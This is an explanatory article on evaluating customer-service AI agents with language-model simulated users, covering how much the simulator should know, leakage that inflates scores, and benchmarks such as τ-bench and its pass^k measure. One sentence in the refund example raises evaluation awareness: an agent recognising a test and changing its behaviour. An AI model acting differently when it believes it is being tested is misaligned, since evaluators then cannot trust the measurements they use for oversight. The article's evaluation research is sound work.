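# Testing conversational AI agents with free-form simulated users, and how much the simulator should be told

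## How scripted tests and free-form simulated users work

A conversational agent is a software system that talks with people in ordinary language and, in most current versions, also acts for them, such as by looking up an order, moving a flight or issuing a refund. Its replies come from a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Before a company releases an agent to customers, its developers want to test it in whole conversations, so someone has to play the customer. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe people hired for this role as slow, expensive and inconsistent. Many developers therefore use a second language model, which reads a short description of a person and what that person wants, then makes up the person's messages as the conversation goes along.

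This second model is called the simulated user, or simulator. A free-form simulator writes each message itself in response to the agent. In a scripted test, the older method, the developer fixes the user's messages, or the rules for choosing them, before the conversation starts. A developer who uses a free-form simulator must also decide how much to tell it. The developer could give it only the information the customer would have, or also tell it how the agent should behave and what the test is for. This choice can change the agent's score.

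### The agent and its tools

An invented shop has an agent that can change delivery addresses. Its developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation begins and that the customer does not see. It might include the shop's name, a rule that the agent must check a customer's postcode before touching an order, and a rule that orders already on the van cannot change. The developer also gives the model tools, which are functions in the shop's own software. One finds an order, and another writes a new address to the database. The model cannot run these functions itself, so it writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This can happen several times before the customer gets a reply.

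System prompts vary from a few lines to many pages. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, includes a short default prompt that tells the model to reason before it acts, describe the tool calls it is about to make, and call a "submit" tool once it has an answer.

A test of an agent can check what it did as well as what it said. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript (the full record of messages and tool calls) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the guide's example of a support test, a frustrated customer needs a refund. Software checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount within $100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns.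 Another language model grades the agent's tone against a rubric.

### One test, step by step

Amazon's and Google's toolkits for agent developers both include free-form simulation as a standard feature, and the two versions work similarly. AWS's *User simulation* manual describes a loop that starts with a fixed opening message from the developer, such as "I need to change the delivery address on my order." The test software sends this message to the agent, which may call a tool before replying. The software passes the reply to the simulator, whose prompt already contains a profile of the customer. The simulator returns some private reasoning, the next message, and a yes-or-no flag for whether the customer has achieved their goal. The software sends the message to the agent, and the loop repeats. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of retail and airline agents, uses the same arrangement.

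A real customer sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a setting for this, described in its *User simulation* manual, and by default it leaves tool calls out of the conversation history that the simulator reads. Luo and Gao, who test business agents at Meta, likewise withhold the agent's instructions, retrieved documents and reasoning from their simulator.

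The conversation ends when the simulator signals that it has finished or when it reaches a cap, which by default is ten turns in Amazon's toolkit and twenty in Google's. Amazon's software also takes an empty message from the simulator to mean that the customer is satisfied. None of these endings means that the agent passed. The simulator can't check whether the agent has really changed the address, so the software scores the finished conversation separately, with checks like those in the refund example.

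Those checks cannot compare each reply with an expected one, because nobody knows in advance which route the conversation will take. AWS therefore rules out expected replies for individual turns in simulated conversations and asks developers for statements about the whole conversation, for example that the agent gave a timeline for resolving the problem. Google's default metrics need an expected reply, so its manual replaces them with one metric that checks for unsupported claims and one that checks for safety.

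### The older, scripted ways

The simplest script is a list of messages, often paired with the answers the developer expects. Some teams copy the list from the log of a real conversation and play it back to each new version of the agent.

Developers commonly test coding agents with something cruder, a single canned reply. *Evaluation Harness*, the testing guide for the open-source coding agent OpenHands, includes a function that replies whenever the agent addresses the user without running a command. Whatever the agent asked, the reply begins "Please continue working on the task on whatever approach you think is suitable" and tells the agent not to ask for human help. After repeated attempts to talk, the reply adds an option to give up. The British institute's software has a similar stock message for models that stop calling tools. A canned reply is sensible enough when the task description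 is complete and the developer only wants to stop the agent from stalling. It cannot show whether the agent asks good questions, because every question gets the same answer.

Dialogue researchers built more responsive scripts well before language models could play a customer. Early versions in the 1990s predicted the user's next move only from the system's last move. Their simulated customers were incoherent because the model had no representation of what the customer wanted. In 2007, *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues at Cambridge, proposed giving the simulated user a goal and an agenda, an approach that researchers used widely for years afterwards. The team used the simulator both to test a prototype system and to train it, and the strategy the system learned from simulated conversations performed well in a study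 with human subjects.

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes how the simulator works. The user's goal consists of constraints (the film, the date) and requests (things the user wants to find out). The simulator turns each constraint into a pending act of informing and each request into a pending act of asking, then stacks these acts on top of a goodbye. At each turn, it takes one or more acts off the top and says them. When the system says something that calls for a response, the simulator adds new acts to the top. The conversation ends when only the goodbye is left. Writers often call this approach rule-based, but strictly it is a probabilistic framework that developers can fill in with fixed rules or with probabilities learned from data.

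Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, built a simulator for booking cinema tickets that had many of the features of the modern test. It drew a goal at random from a file, and the agent had no access to that goal. A dialogue succeeded only if the agent answered every request and booked the right tickets within a turn limit. The simulator turned each dialogue act into a sentence with a hand-written template if it had one, and otherwise with a small neural network trained on 280 annotated dialogues. The simulated customer could express only 11 kinds of intent and 29 kinds of detail, such as the cinema or the start time. Li and colleagues found the rules time-consuming to write, and noted that their simulated customers never changed their minds. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reported the same difficulty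 with rules for restaurant search, a simple task that still had many corner cases, though the developer did not have to annotate thousands of dialogues.

### Where a script breaks

All of these tests can give the wrong result when the agent does something the developer did not foresee. Suppose the shop's developer wrote a test when the agent used to ask for the order number, then the new address, then confirmation. After the opening request to change the address, the scripted replies are "It's order 4471", "12 Mill Lane, please" and "Yes, that's right, thanks." A new version of the agent asks for a postcode first and gets the order number. It explains that it needs a postcode and gets the street address. It asks once more and gets "Yes, that's right, thanks." The test records a failure because the address in the database has not changed, even though the agent followed its instructions throughout.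 An agent that wrongly skipped the postcode check might have passed.

A free-form simulator with the postcode among its facts gives it when the agent asks, then gives the order number when the agent asks for that. If the agent asks for both in one message, the simulator answers both. Google's manual uses this case to explain why the feature exists. If the agent replies that the parcel leaves tonight and offers a collection point, the simulator can ask whether the driver could still be redirected.

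Real logs break in the same way. Luo and Gao note that a recorded "yes" or "that one" stops making sense once the agent asks a different question or gives its answers in another order. Scripts also break when the agent's output varies between runs. In *Announcing User Simulation in ADK Evaluation* (Melnyk and Sangameswaran, 2025), the example agent can roll dice and check whether a number is prime. The simulator is told to ask for a roll of a 20-sided die and then ask about the result. In the sample conversation the agent rolls a 17 and the simulator asks whether 17 is prime; in the sample results the agent rolls a 16 and the simulator asks about 16. A script that asked about 17 would fit about one run in twenty.

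Free-form simulators can go wrong by improvising too much. If the agent asks for a phone number that the prompt does not contain, the language model may well invent one, and the agent's search will then fail through no fault of the agent. Luo and Gao forbid their simulator from inventing information it was not given, unless a test calls for an uncooperative customer.

### What each is good for

Scripts still have advantages. The user's messages are identical every time, so when a score drops between two versions of an agent, the developer knows that the user's side did not cause it. With a free-form simulator, the user's messages can change as well as the agent. The developers of Strands Agents, another Amazon toolkit, warn that loosely specified simulated users drift between runs, until a team can no longer tell a real regression from random variation. A failed script is also quick to diagnose,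 because the developer can look for the turn where the expected and actual replies differ. Replaying a script costs nothing beyond running the agent, whereas a simulated user requires another paid model call for each of its turns.

Scripted tests are repeatable only up to a point. Anthropic points out that agents vary from run to run, so even a fixed list of messages needs several trials. The cost argument for scripts has also weakened. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) ran a simulator against a commercial chat agent and reported that a full evaluation cycle cost 17 cents, by his estimate more than 6,000 times cheaper than having people do the same work. Scripts also take work to maintain. Melnyk and Sangameswaran, who work on Google's toolkit, describe developers writing dozens of pairs of messages and expected answers, which then break at the slightest change in the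 agent.

Free-form simulated users vary their phrasing and follow-up questions on each run, even with the same profile. They can also continue after a misunderstanding or a detour, so the test reaches situations that a script never gets to. Maiorano's study offers some evidence on whether this finds different faults. He tested the same agent with fixed questions and with simulated customers who had goals to pursue. One such customer first asked which option had the highest score and then told the agent to apply it to a project. The agent got the first part right but answered the second by pointing to the settings panel. This pattern occurred in 23 per cent of the scenarios that combined a question with an action, and each reply would have passed if judged by itself. Across the agent's quality scores, the rank correlation between the two methods lay between -0.15 and 0.14 within a single synchronised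 run. Maiorano concludes that the methods complement each other. That is plausible, but the study covers one product and has one author. The settings panel example is better evidence than the low correlations, because two noisy measures of the same thing would also correlate weakly.

The two methods can be combined, and Luo and Gao's "adaptive replay" is in effect a hybrid. They extract from a real conversation everything the customer wanted and every answer the customer gave. Their simulator then works through the wants one at a time, keeping the original wording where it still fits and rephrasing as little as possible where it does not. It must express every original intent and add none. Before using a simulator, they check, among other things, that repeated runs against an unchanged agent do not noticeably change the scores. This approach recovers part of the repeatability of scripted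 tests but requires a good deal of curation.

Without detailed instructions, simulated users also behave differently from real ones. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, the first simulated users wrote grammatical replies several paragraphs long, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told them to match their language to the character and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many conversations then ended in apparent frustration. Simulated users in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) were more polite and asked more questions than real ones, and Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found them more likely to ask for everything at once.

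### What the simulator reads

Developers correct such habits by changing the simulator's context, which is all the text it receives. The context has six parts, which are easiest to see in the address test.

| Part of the context | What it holds | In the address test |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who the person is | A retired teacher who orders online twice a year |
| Goal | What the person wants from the conversation | To have the parcel go to her daughter's house |
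| Facts | Details she could supply if asked | Order number, postcode, new address |
| Behavioural instructions | How to act and write | Keep messages short; get impatient if the agent repeats a question |
| Rules of the test | How to play the part and when to stop | Write only the customer's messages; send the stop signal when done |
| History | The conversation so far | Every message between her and the agent |

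Developers seldom keep these parts so separate. Amazon's profile has one field for the goal, another for traits such as patience or expertise, and a third, called context, for both identity and facts. Google's version puts the goal in a "conversation plan", which Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes as a hidden instruction to the simulated user. The plan may also say how to react if the agent asks certain questions, so it can hold facts and behavioural instructions too. The rules of the test come mostly from the toolkit's default prompt, which the developer can overwrite.

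Behaviour gets the most detailed treatment. Google's toolkit comes with ready-made personas, two of which differ in how much they require of the agent. The "expert" volunteers details and corrects the agent's mistakes, while the "novice" waits for questions and corrects nothing. Developers can also write their own personas. The manual's example is an impatient user who keeps every reply under ten words and omits polite phrases, and it includes criteria for checking whether the simulator followed the instructions.

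Google's toolkit can also generate the scenarios from the definition of the agent under test. That saves labour, but the simulated customers may tend to ask for things the agent can already do.

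## The argument for telling the simulator little

Generating simulated customers from the agent's own definition is a mild case of a wider problem, in which information from the agent's side of the conversation reaches the customer's side. The argument against allowing this starts from the fact that real customers lack such information. Someone who writes to a shop about a leaking kettle has not read the agent's system prompt and does not know which tools the agent can call or what its developers would count as the right answer. The agent does not know about the leak until the customer mentions it. This situation, in which each party knows things the other does not, is usually called information asymmetry.

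Much of a support agent's work is finding out which order the customer means, what went wrong and when, and explaining rules the customer has never seen. A simulator whose prompt contains the rules or the expected answer can do part of this work for the agent. It may volunteer a detail that the agent should have asked for, argue when the agent heads towards the wrong outcome, or word a message in a way that gives the test away. If the agent then passes, its developer still doesn't know whether it would have asked for the missing detail.

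Whether the simulator volunteers details matters because language models do much worse when they receive details piecemeal. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user release at most one piece per turn. One arithmetic problem, for example, began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and the rate at which he made snowballs came later. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 90 per cent with the whole instruction at the start and 65 per cent with the pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too early and then build on it even when it was wrong. All 15 date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, a simulator that front-loads (gives all the relevant details at the start) replaces the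 harder test with the easier one, and the final score doesn't show that this has happened.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built this reasoning into the test for a food-delivery support agent that serves seven regions. Their software splits each test case before the conversation begins. The simulated customer gets a goal, some starting knowledge, and a set of reactions, each locked to a signal that a real customer could notice. A separate program holds the order records and carries out refunds. Only the software that judges the finished conversation reads the expected outcome. At turn *t*, the simulator may use

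K_t = k_0 ∪ {r_i : signal s_i has appeared in what the customer has seen so far}

where k_0 is the starting knowledge and r_i is the reaction that signal s_i unlocks. In one case the records show an order as delivered, but the customer never received it. The simulator opens by reporting that the order has not arrived. It cannot dispute the delivery until the agent has looked up the order and told the customer what the records show. An agent that skips the lookup never reaches the dispute.

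Jiang and colleagues describe two "self-confirming loops" that this split prevents. In one, the simulated customer reveals a result that the agent has not yet produced, giving it the expected answer. In the other, the simulated business moves along the expected path without any action from the agent. This is a design argument. Their ablation experiments concern how the agent learns from its mistakes, so *CARE* gives no figure for how much a simulator that leaked such information would have raised the scores.

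### One refund test at three levels

The following case is invented to illustrate the steps, and its messages are plausible guesses. An online shop refunds unwanted goods for 30 days, and faulty goods for 90 days if the customer sends a photograph of the fault. Dana Reed bought a £35 kettle seven weeks ago, and it leaks. The agent should find out about the leak, ask for a photograph and refund the £35 to her card. Three developers test the same agent on this case, and each gives the simulator a different amount of information.

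| What the simulator reads | Likely opening message | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and goal: Dana Reed, who bought a kettle and wants her money back | "Hi, I'd like a refund for a kettle I bought from you." | Nothing; the whole task remains |
| The same, plus the refund policy and the correct outcome | "Hi, my kettle has started leaking. It's within the 90 days and I can send a photo, so please refund the £35 to my card." | Ask why she wants a refund, work out which time limit applies, request the photograph |
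| The same, plus a note that the test checks whether the agent asks for a photograph before refunding | "Hi, I'd like a refund for a faulty kettle. Do you need any proof from me before you pay it?" | Remember the check that the developer wrote the test to examine |

If the simulator has the shortest prompt, an agent that never asks why Dana wants a refund will apply the 30-day limit, turn her away and rightly fail the test. When the prompt also includes the policy and the outcome, the same agent passes, because the simulator's opening message gives the reason and the limit and offers the photograph. If the agent still refuses, the simulator can reply that faulty goods get 90 days, whereas a real Dana might say "oh, OK" and leave.

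Telling the simulator the purpose of the test causes a narrower problem. The conversation is then about the photograph from the first message. The simulator could instead loudly refuse to send a photograph, which would make the test harder than most real conversations. Either way, the simulator's wording may be enough like an audit that the agent's model recognises a test, and this evaluation awareness may change its behaviour.

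### Leaks that changed the scores

A simulator that has the answer can give it away. *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) examined iEvaLM, a method for testing systems that recommend films in conversation. Its simulator's prompt included the titles of the films that the recommender was meant to find, and the simulator sometimes named one. On ReDial, a dataset of film conversations, ChatGPT and a specialised recommender, UniCRS, each ranked a correct film first about 22 per cent of the time. When Zhu and colleagues discarded the successes that came after the simulator had named a title, the figures fell to 14.9 per cent for ChatGPT and 8.1 per cent for UniCRS.

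Discarding successes exaggerates the damage, since the recommender might have found some of those films anyway. The team also built a replacement simulator that read only the target films' attributes, which allows a cleaner comparison. With it, ChatGPT scored 20.9 per cent, hardly less than before, and UniCRS scored 7.3 per cent. The new simulator also had separate prompts for chatting, answering questions and reacting to suggestions, so the missing titles may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the old simulator had hidden a nearly threefold gap between the two systems. On a second dataset, the simulator's slips had little effect because most of the leakage came from the recorded conversations that opened each test.

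If a simulated person confides in anyone who asks, a test cannot distinguish a chatbot that asks many questions from one that makes people willing to talk. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, a study of chatbots that offer emotional company, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) put each thing the simulated person might confide behind one of five gates. The chatbot opens gates by, for example, naming a feeling accurately, and loses progress toward opening them by judging or lecturing. When the team removed the gate information from the simulator's training data, the ranking of 12 systems shifted by more than it did in a rerun with a new random seed, although no single system's score changed detectably. This shows that rules about disclosure affect the ranking, but not which ranking real users would agree with.

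### The 2024 experiment on omniscient simulation

Those two studies changed what one simulator had to work with. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, varied what both parties to a conversation could see. They used 90 invented social situations, such as haggling over an antique chair or two strangers at a party working out whether they have a friend in common. Each situation had two characters with private goals, and the team generated the conversations in three ways:

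- One model read everything about both characters and wrote the whole dialogue.
- Two models played one character each, and each read only its own character's goal and secrets.
- Two models played one character each, and each could also read the other's goal and secrets.

The team ran 450 simulations for each model and setting, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10. Overall, characters did significantly better when one model wrote both sides, or when the two models could see each other's goals, than when the goals stayed private.

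The source of the single author's advantage differed by task. In the search for a mutual friend, letting two models see each other's information raised their scores to about the level of the single author. The single author's characters typically named the friend 13 per cent of the way through the conversation, before they could have known the name, compared with 39 per cent for models with private goals. In bargaining, pairs that could see each other's target price still did significantly worse than the single author. The single author closed the sale in 94 per cent of its dialogues, while the models with private goals did so in only 30 per cent and tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

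Human judges also found dialogues more natural when a single author wrote both sides. The models with private goals were wordy, and telling them to be brief did not easily fix this. Pairs that could see each other's goals sounded about as unnatural as pairs that could not, so the fluency seems to come from having one author rather than from shared information. A developer therefore can't take a smooth, successful conversation as a sign that the two sides were properly separate.

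Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on the dialogues in which one model wrote both sides, and tested it again with private goals. It closed 93 per cent of sales but barely improved at finding mutual friends. In the published example, it gives one name after another as if it could see the other person's list. The result matters to developers who also use simulated conversations as training data.

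The experiment supports the argument only indirectly. It used two old models and tested social role-play, with no tools, policies or customer database. None of its settings exactly matches a leaky agent test, in which the simulator usually has the agent's information but the agent doesn't have the simulator's. The mutual-friend task is closest to a refund conversation, because in both, each party has facts the other needs.

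### What goes wrong when the simulator has too little

The opposing argument is strong. The shortest prompt in the refund example leaves out Dana's order number, so the simulator may well invent one when the agent asks. Even an explicit instruction may not prevent this. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, describe a simulated traveller that was told it did not have its credit card details but invented a card when the booking required one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, guards against this with a list of facts the simulated user may disclose and a fixed reply of "I don't know" for everything else, which makes the prompt longer.

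Gaps in the simulator's instructions also make runs hard to compare. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by comparing the final database with a single correct one. If the instruction omits the customer's preferred payment method, the simulator may choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and one of those choices makes the agent fail even though it did nothing wrong. The team therefore rewrote each instruction until they were confident that only one outcome was possible, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities they had missed.

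This fix has a drawback that matters for the argument for minimal context. In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. Her instruction adds that if she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. The shop allows a customer to return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. A real customer would learn of that limit from the agent, but Mei's instruction already reflects it before the conversation starts, so the simulator hints at the rule if it mentions her preference early.

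A simulator can also stray from its goal over a long conversation. Mehri and colleagues estimated failure rates of 10 to 40 per cent for the openly available models they tested as simulated users. Some accepted store credit when their instructions ruled it out, some asked to return an item they were meant to exchange, and some left before the agent had replied. *AURA* (2025) reports that the simulated traveller departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations from τ-bench, sometimes by volunteering too much information.

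More recent simulators also drift from their goals. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that 137 of 500 conversations failed under a baseline prompt. Goal drift, such as skipping a step or attempting tasks out of order, accounted for half of the deviations that a judging model found. In a sample of the conversations, the agent chose the right tool 99.98 per cent of the time, so the simulator caused nearly all the failures. A more elaborate simulation method reduced the failures from 137 to 34. Mehri and colleagues achieved a smaller gain, of up to 5.4 percentage points, by showing the simulator an updated checklist of its goals before every reply. The checklist gives the simulator more context but no information about the agent.

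A short prompt also leaves the simulator with its default manner. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) attributes this to training, since developers optimise language models to be helpful assistants and telling such a model to "act human" does little. As a result, the simulated customers in *Lost in Simulation* are polite and forthcoming, and may be easier to serve than real ones. Descriptions of real users' knowledge and writing style can help. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), they raised the correlation with human ratings of AI assistants from 0.61 to 0.77.

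A model given a short prompt can still use knowledge that the person it simulates would lack. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the short backstories that people had read before writing search queries. For a backstory about a friend worried by mad cow disease after a trip to Britain, people searched for something like "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model searched for "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms a worried friend might learn only from the results. With a plain prompt, 33.5 per cent of the models' queries contained at least one such term. An instruction to stay within the backstory cut that to 20.7 per cent. The automatic labelling was rough, and human checkers agreed that about 45 per cent of a sample of the flagged terms required research. These terms also explained very little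 of the difference in overall search scores.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in simulated surveys. They told simulated respondents that they had never heard of some obscure product or organisation. The respondents denied knowing it when asked directly, but they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names. Lee and colleagues suggest that leaked knowledge could make simulated customers too cooperative and inflate agents' scores, though their experiment measured only survey ratings. The finding is still relevant to popular domains, because a model that has read thousands of returns policies can guess at Dana's 90 days without the developer's help.

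The best evidence for adding context on purpose comes from *SAGE* (2025). Shea, Lu and colleagues gave simulators business material, including profiles of a company's ideal customers, product catalogues and answers to frequent questions. The conversations became more realistic and varied, and they exposed up to 33 per cent more agent errors. This counts against the view that every extra line in the prompt is contamination. A customer who knows what the shop sells can ask about particular products, which gives the agent more chances to be wrong.

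### Three questions inside the word "minimal"

Some of this disagreement is about wording. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes the designer's problem as giving the simulator enough information to be realistic while withholding whatever would "trivialize the task". The word "minimal" suggests a single choice between telling the simulator too little and too much, but the designer has three separate decisions to make.

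The argument from information asymmetry applies directly to what the user knows, so the simulator should be told only what the person it plays would know. Dana knows her order number, roughly when the kettle arrived and that it leaks, so the simulator should have all of that. It should not have the correct outcome or the agent's internal rules. Published material falls in between, because some customers read the returns page and quote it. A Dana who mentions the 90 days is therefore a legitimate test customer, provided the developer doesn't use her to test whether the agent can work out which limit applies. Most of the material in *SAGE* meets the same standard, because shops show their catalogues to everyone.

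Instructions about how the simulated user should behave lengthen the prompt but need not add any knowledge a customer would lack, and many of them preserve the information gap between user and agent. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, the simulator must answer only what the agent asks. For example, a user who asks to send a friend "my share" of last night's tickets gives the friend's name and the amount only when the agent asks for each. Laban and colleagues gave their simulator the entire task instruction but had it reveal one piece per turn. *PersonaForge* (2026) requires short messages and a single question per turn, and forbids the simulator from showing any awareness of being an AI.

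Some designers rely on such rules much more heavily. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives the simulated user the reference answer in its mathematics conversations, so that the simulator can tell whether the assistant is right. The simulator may point out a wrong step but must never reveal the answer or hint at it. This works only if the simulator follows the rule, and even with the instruction in Ma and colleagues' study, one query in five contained a suspect term. Keeping a fact out of the prompt is safer than forbidding the simulator to use it, although the model may supply the fact anyway, as happened with the 90 days.

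**Whether the simulator knows the purpose of the test.** Two recent benchmarks make opposite choices. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which tests agents on financial tasks, bans evaluation vocabulary such as "cutoff" from its simulator's prompts. *RealCLI* (2026), which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, tells its simulator that it is taking part in an authorised evaluation. That simulator also decides when to release information and when to send prepared probes, which it must quote word for word, and it would struggle to do this without some account of the test. Its rules still forbid it to reveal withheld information early or to describe anything on the computer that the user could not know. The refund test needs no probes, and its simulator can do without a note on the photograph. A prompt with Dana's order details and an instruction to answer only what the agent asks would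 be several times longer than the shortest one in the table, but it would reveal no more of the shop's policy.

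## What benchmarks with simulated users show about agents

Even a detailed brief for Dana leaves some questions open, such as whether she would accept store credit. τ-bench settles such questions before the conversation starts by specifying what its simulated customers want, often including which payment card to use, so a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Many later benchmarks copy or extend this design.

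### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Yao and colleagues invented a shop with 1,000 orders and an airline with 2,000 reservations, and wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. Each business keeps its records in a database that neither the agent nor the simulated customer can read directly. The agent has a policy document and functions for looking up and changing records. The simulated customer, which GPT-4 played in the original experiments, sees only a written instruction and the conversation so far, not the policy or the agent's function calls.

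In one example, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each. She also wants to know how much she would save with the return and how much with the exchange. The instruction describes her as sad, in debt and "very brief".

A good run goes roughly as follows. The simulator makes both requests in one message. The agent finds her account from her name and postcode and opens the order, which has already arrived. The policy rules out doing both, so the agent has to ask her to choose. It also has to work out that she would get $54.04 back for the bottle or save $41.64 through the exchange. She chooses the return, which saves her more. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return function with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

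The score for the conversation is

r = r_action × r_output

and each factor is either 0 or 1. The agent earns r_action = 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct return would produce. It earns r_output = 1 if its messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that processes the exchange fails, and so does one that makes the right return without ever mentioning $41.64. An agent that returns the bottle without asking her to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still scores 1, a gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

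This scoring is fast and needs no human judge because the team had rewritten the instructions to allow only one outcome. It also lets them run one task dozens of times and apply the same standard to each run. But the instructions settle in advance things that a real customer would decide during the conversation. The team also refined the instructions by watching a GPT-4 Turbo agent attempt the tasks, which they note may have introduced some bias.

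The instructions still leave out most of the policy. In one task the customer wants to exchange "a couple of items", and the agent processes the first item separately. The customer agrees, not knowing that the shop allows only one exchange per order, so the second item can no longer be exchanged. Yao and colleagues count this as the agent's failure, because real customers don't know such rules either. A simulator that had read the policy might have objected in time and hidden the mistake.

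### Running the same task many times

A customer gets one conversation, so a shop cares whether its agent succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task. If the agent succeeds in c out of n runs, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent handles Dana's refund correctly in 6 runs out of 8. Its success rate is 75 per cent. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21 per cent. Multiplying 0.75 by itself four times would give 32 per cent. That shortcut runs too high on average, because a rate measured over eight runs is noisy and taking its fourth power exaggerates the lucky results more than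 the unlucky ones.

Coding benchmarks often instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100 per cent, since only two runs failed. This measure suits a programmer who can generate four versions and keep the one that works.

Averaging over tasks also separates agents that a plain success rate would rank equally. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^k of 50 per cent however large k is, while an agent that solves every task half the time has a pass^4 of about 6 per cent. A developer can work around the first agent's failures, for example by sending the tasks it never solves to human staff.

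The 2024 scores are now out of date. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, completed 61.2 per cent of the shop tasks and 35.2 per cent of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25 per cent. Removing the policy from its prompt lowered its score by only 4.4 points in the shop but by 22.4 in the airline, whose rules are harder to guess. A high shop score was therefore weak evidence that the agent was using the policy.

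In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on τ-bench, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times. For a task with success rate p, their consistency score is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Dana's agent, with 6 passes out of 8, would score 0.25. Consistency was low for every model. Over two years of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, though the gains were larger on τ-bench than on a second benchmark of web research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

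The same study shows that a run can fail even when neither the agent nor the simulated user makes a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues cite a check that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They used only the other 26, on which the agents were markedly more accurate. Some of the low airline scores from earlier years therefore reflect errors in the benchmark. The 40-run check that Yao and colleagues describe covered the shop tasks.

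### Scores on the successors

Benchmark designers have kept making the tasks harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms business in which the customer can also use tools to act on the shared system. *VitaBench* (2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has no policy document, and the agent has to work out from 66 tools how food delivery, restaurant visits and travel bookings fit together. On tasks that span these services, the best model at publication, OpenAI's o3, succeeded 30.0 per cent of the time, and no model had a pass^4 above 6 per cent. Newer models may well do better.

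The most recent successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a coding agent can build a customer-service agent. The coding agent gets a business's records, an existing codebase and a client who holds the requirements. Simulated customers then try out the agent it builds. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9 per cent of these conversations, against 82.2 per cent for an expert-written reference agent. One reason the team gives is that the coding agents told the client almost nothing.

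### Requests that arrive in pieces

Single-prompt tests cannot show whether an agent keeps track of a request explained over several messages. The clearest evidence on this is still the sharp drop in performance that Laban and colleagues found when a simulated user revealed each task in pieces. Their design includes several checks that help explain the drop.

One test put all the pieces of the instructions in a single message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so cutting up the instructions had itself lost little. Another test ran each combination of model and task ten times. Best-case performance (the 90th percentile of the ten runs) fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Most of the damage was therefore to reliability, which pass^k is meant to measure. Setting both models to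 their least random mode hardly helped. A gap of around 30 points remained in conversation, compared with 2.8 points for GPT-4o in that mode with complete instructions.

Laban and colleagues also tried having the simulated user repeat everything in a final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well short of the 90.9 it scored when the same list was the only message. GPT-4o had the same facts by the end in both cases, but in the first it also had the earlier, muddled conversation in its context.

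The team split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and the drop appeared even with two, so it doesn't require a user who gives facts one at a time, as people rarely do. The test is otherwise generous to the model. The user always supplies every fact in the end, and the model gets several tries because the conversation stops only when an attempt is correct or the facts run out. Simulator errors can't account for the result either, since they worked against the model in fewer than 2 per cent of the several hundred conversations that the team checked by hand.

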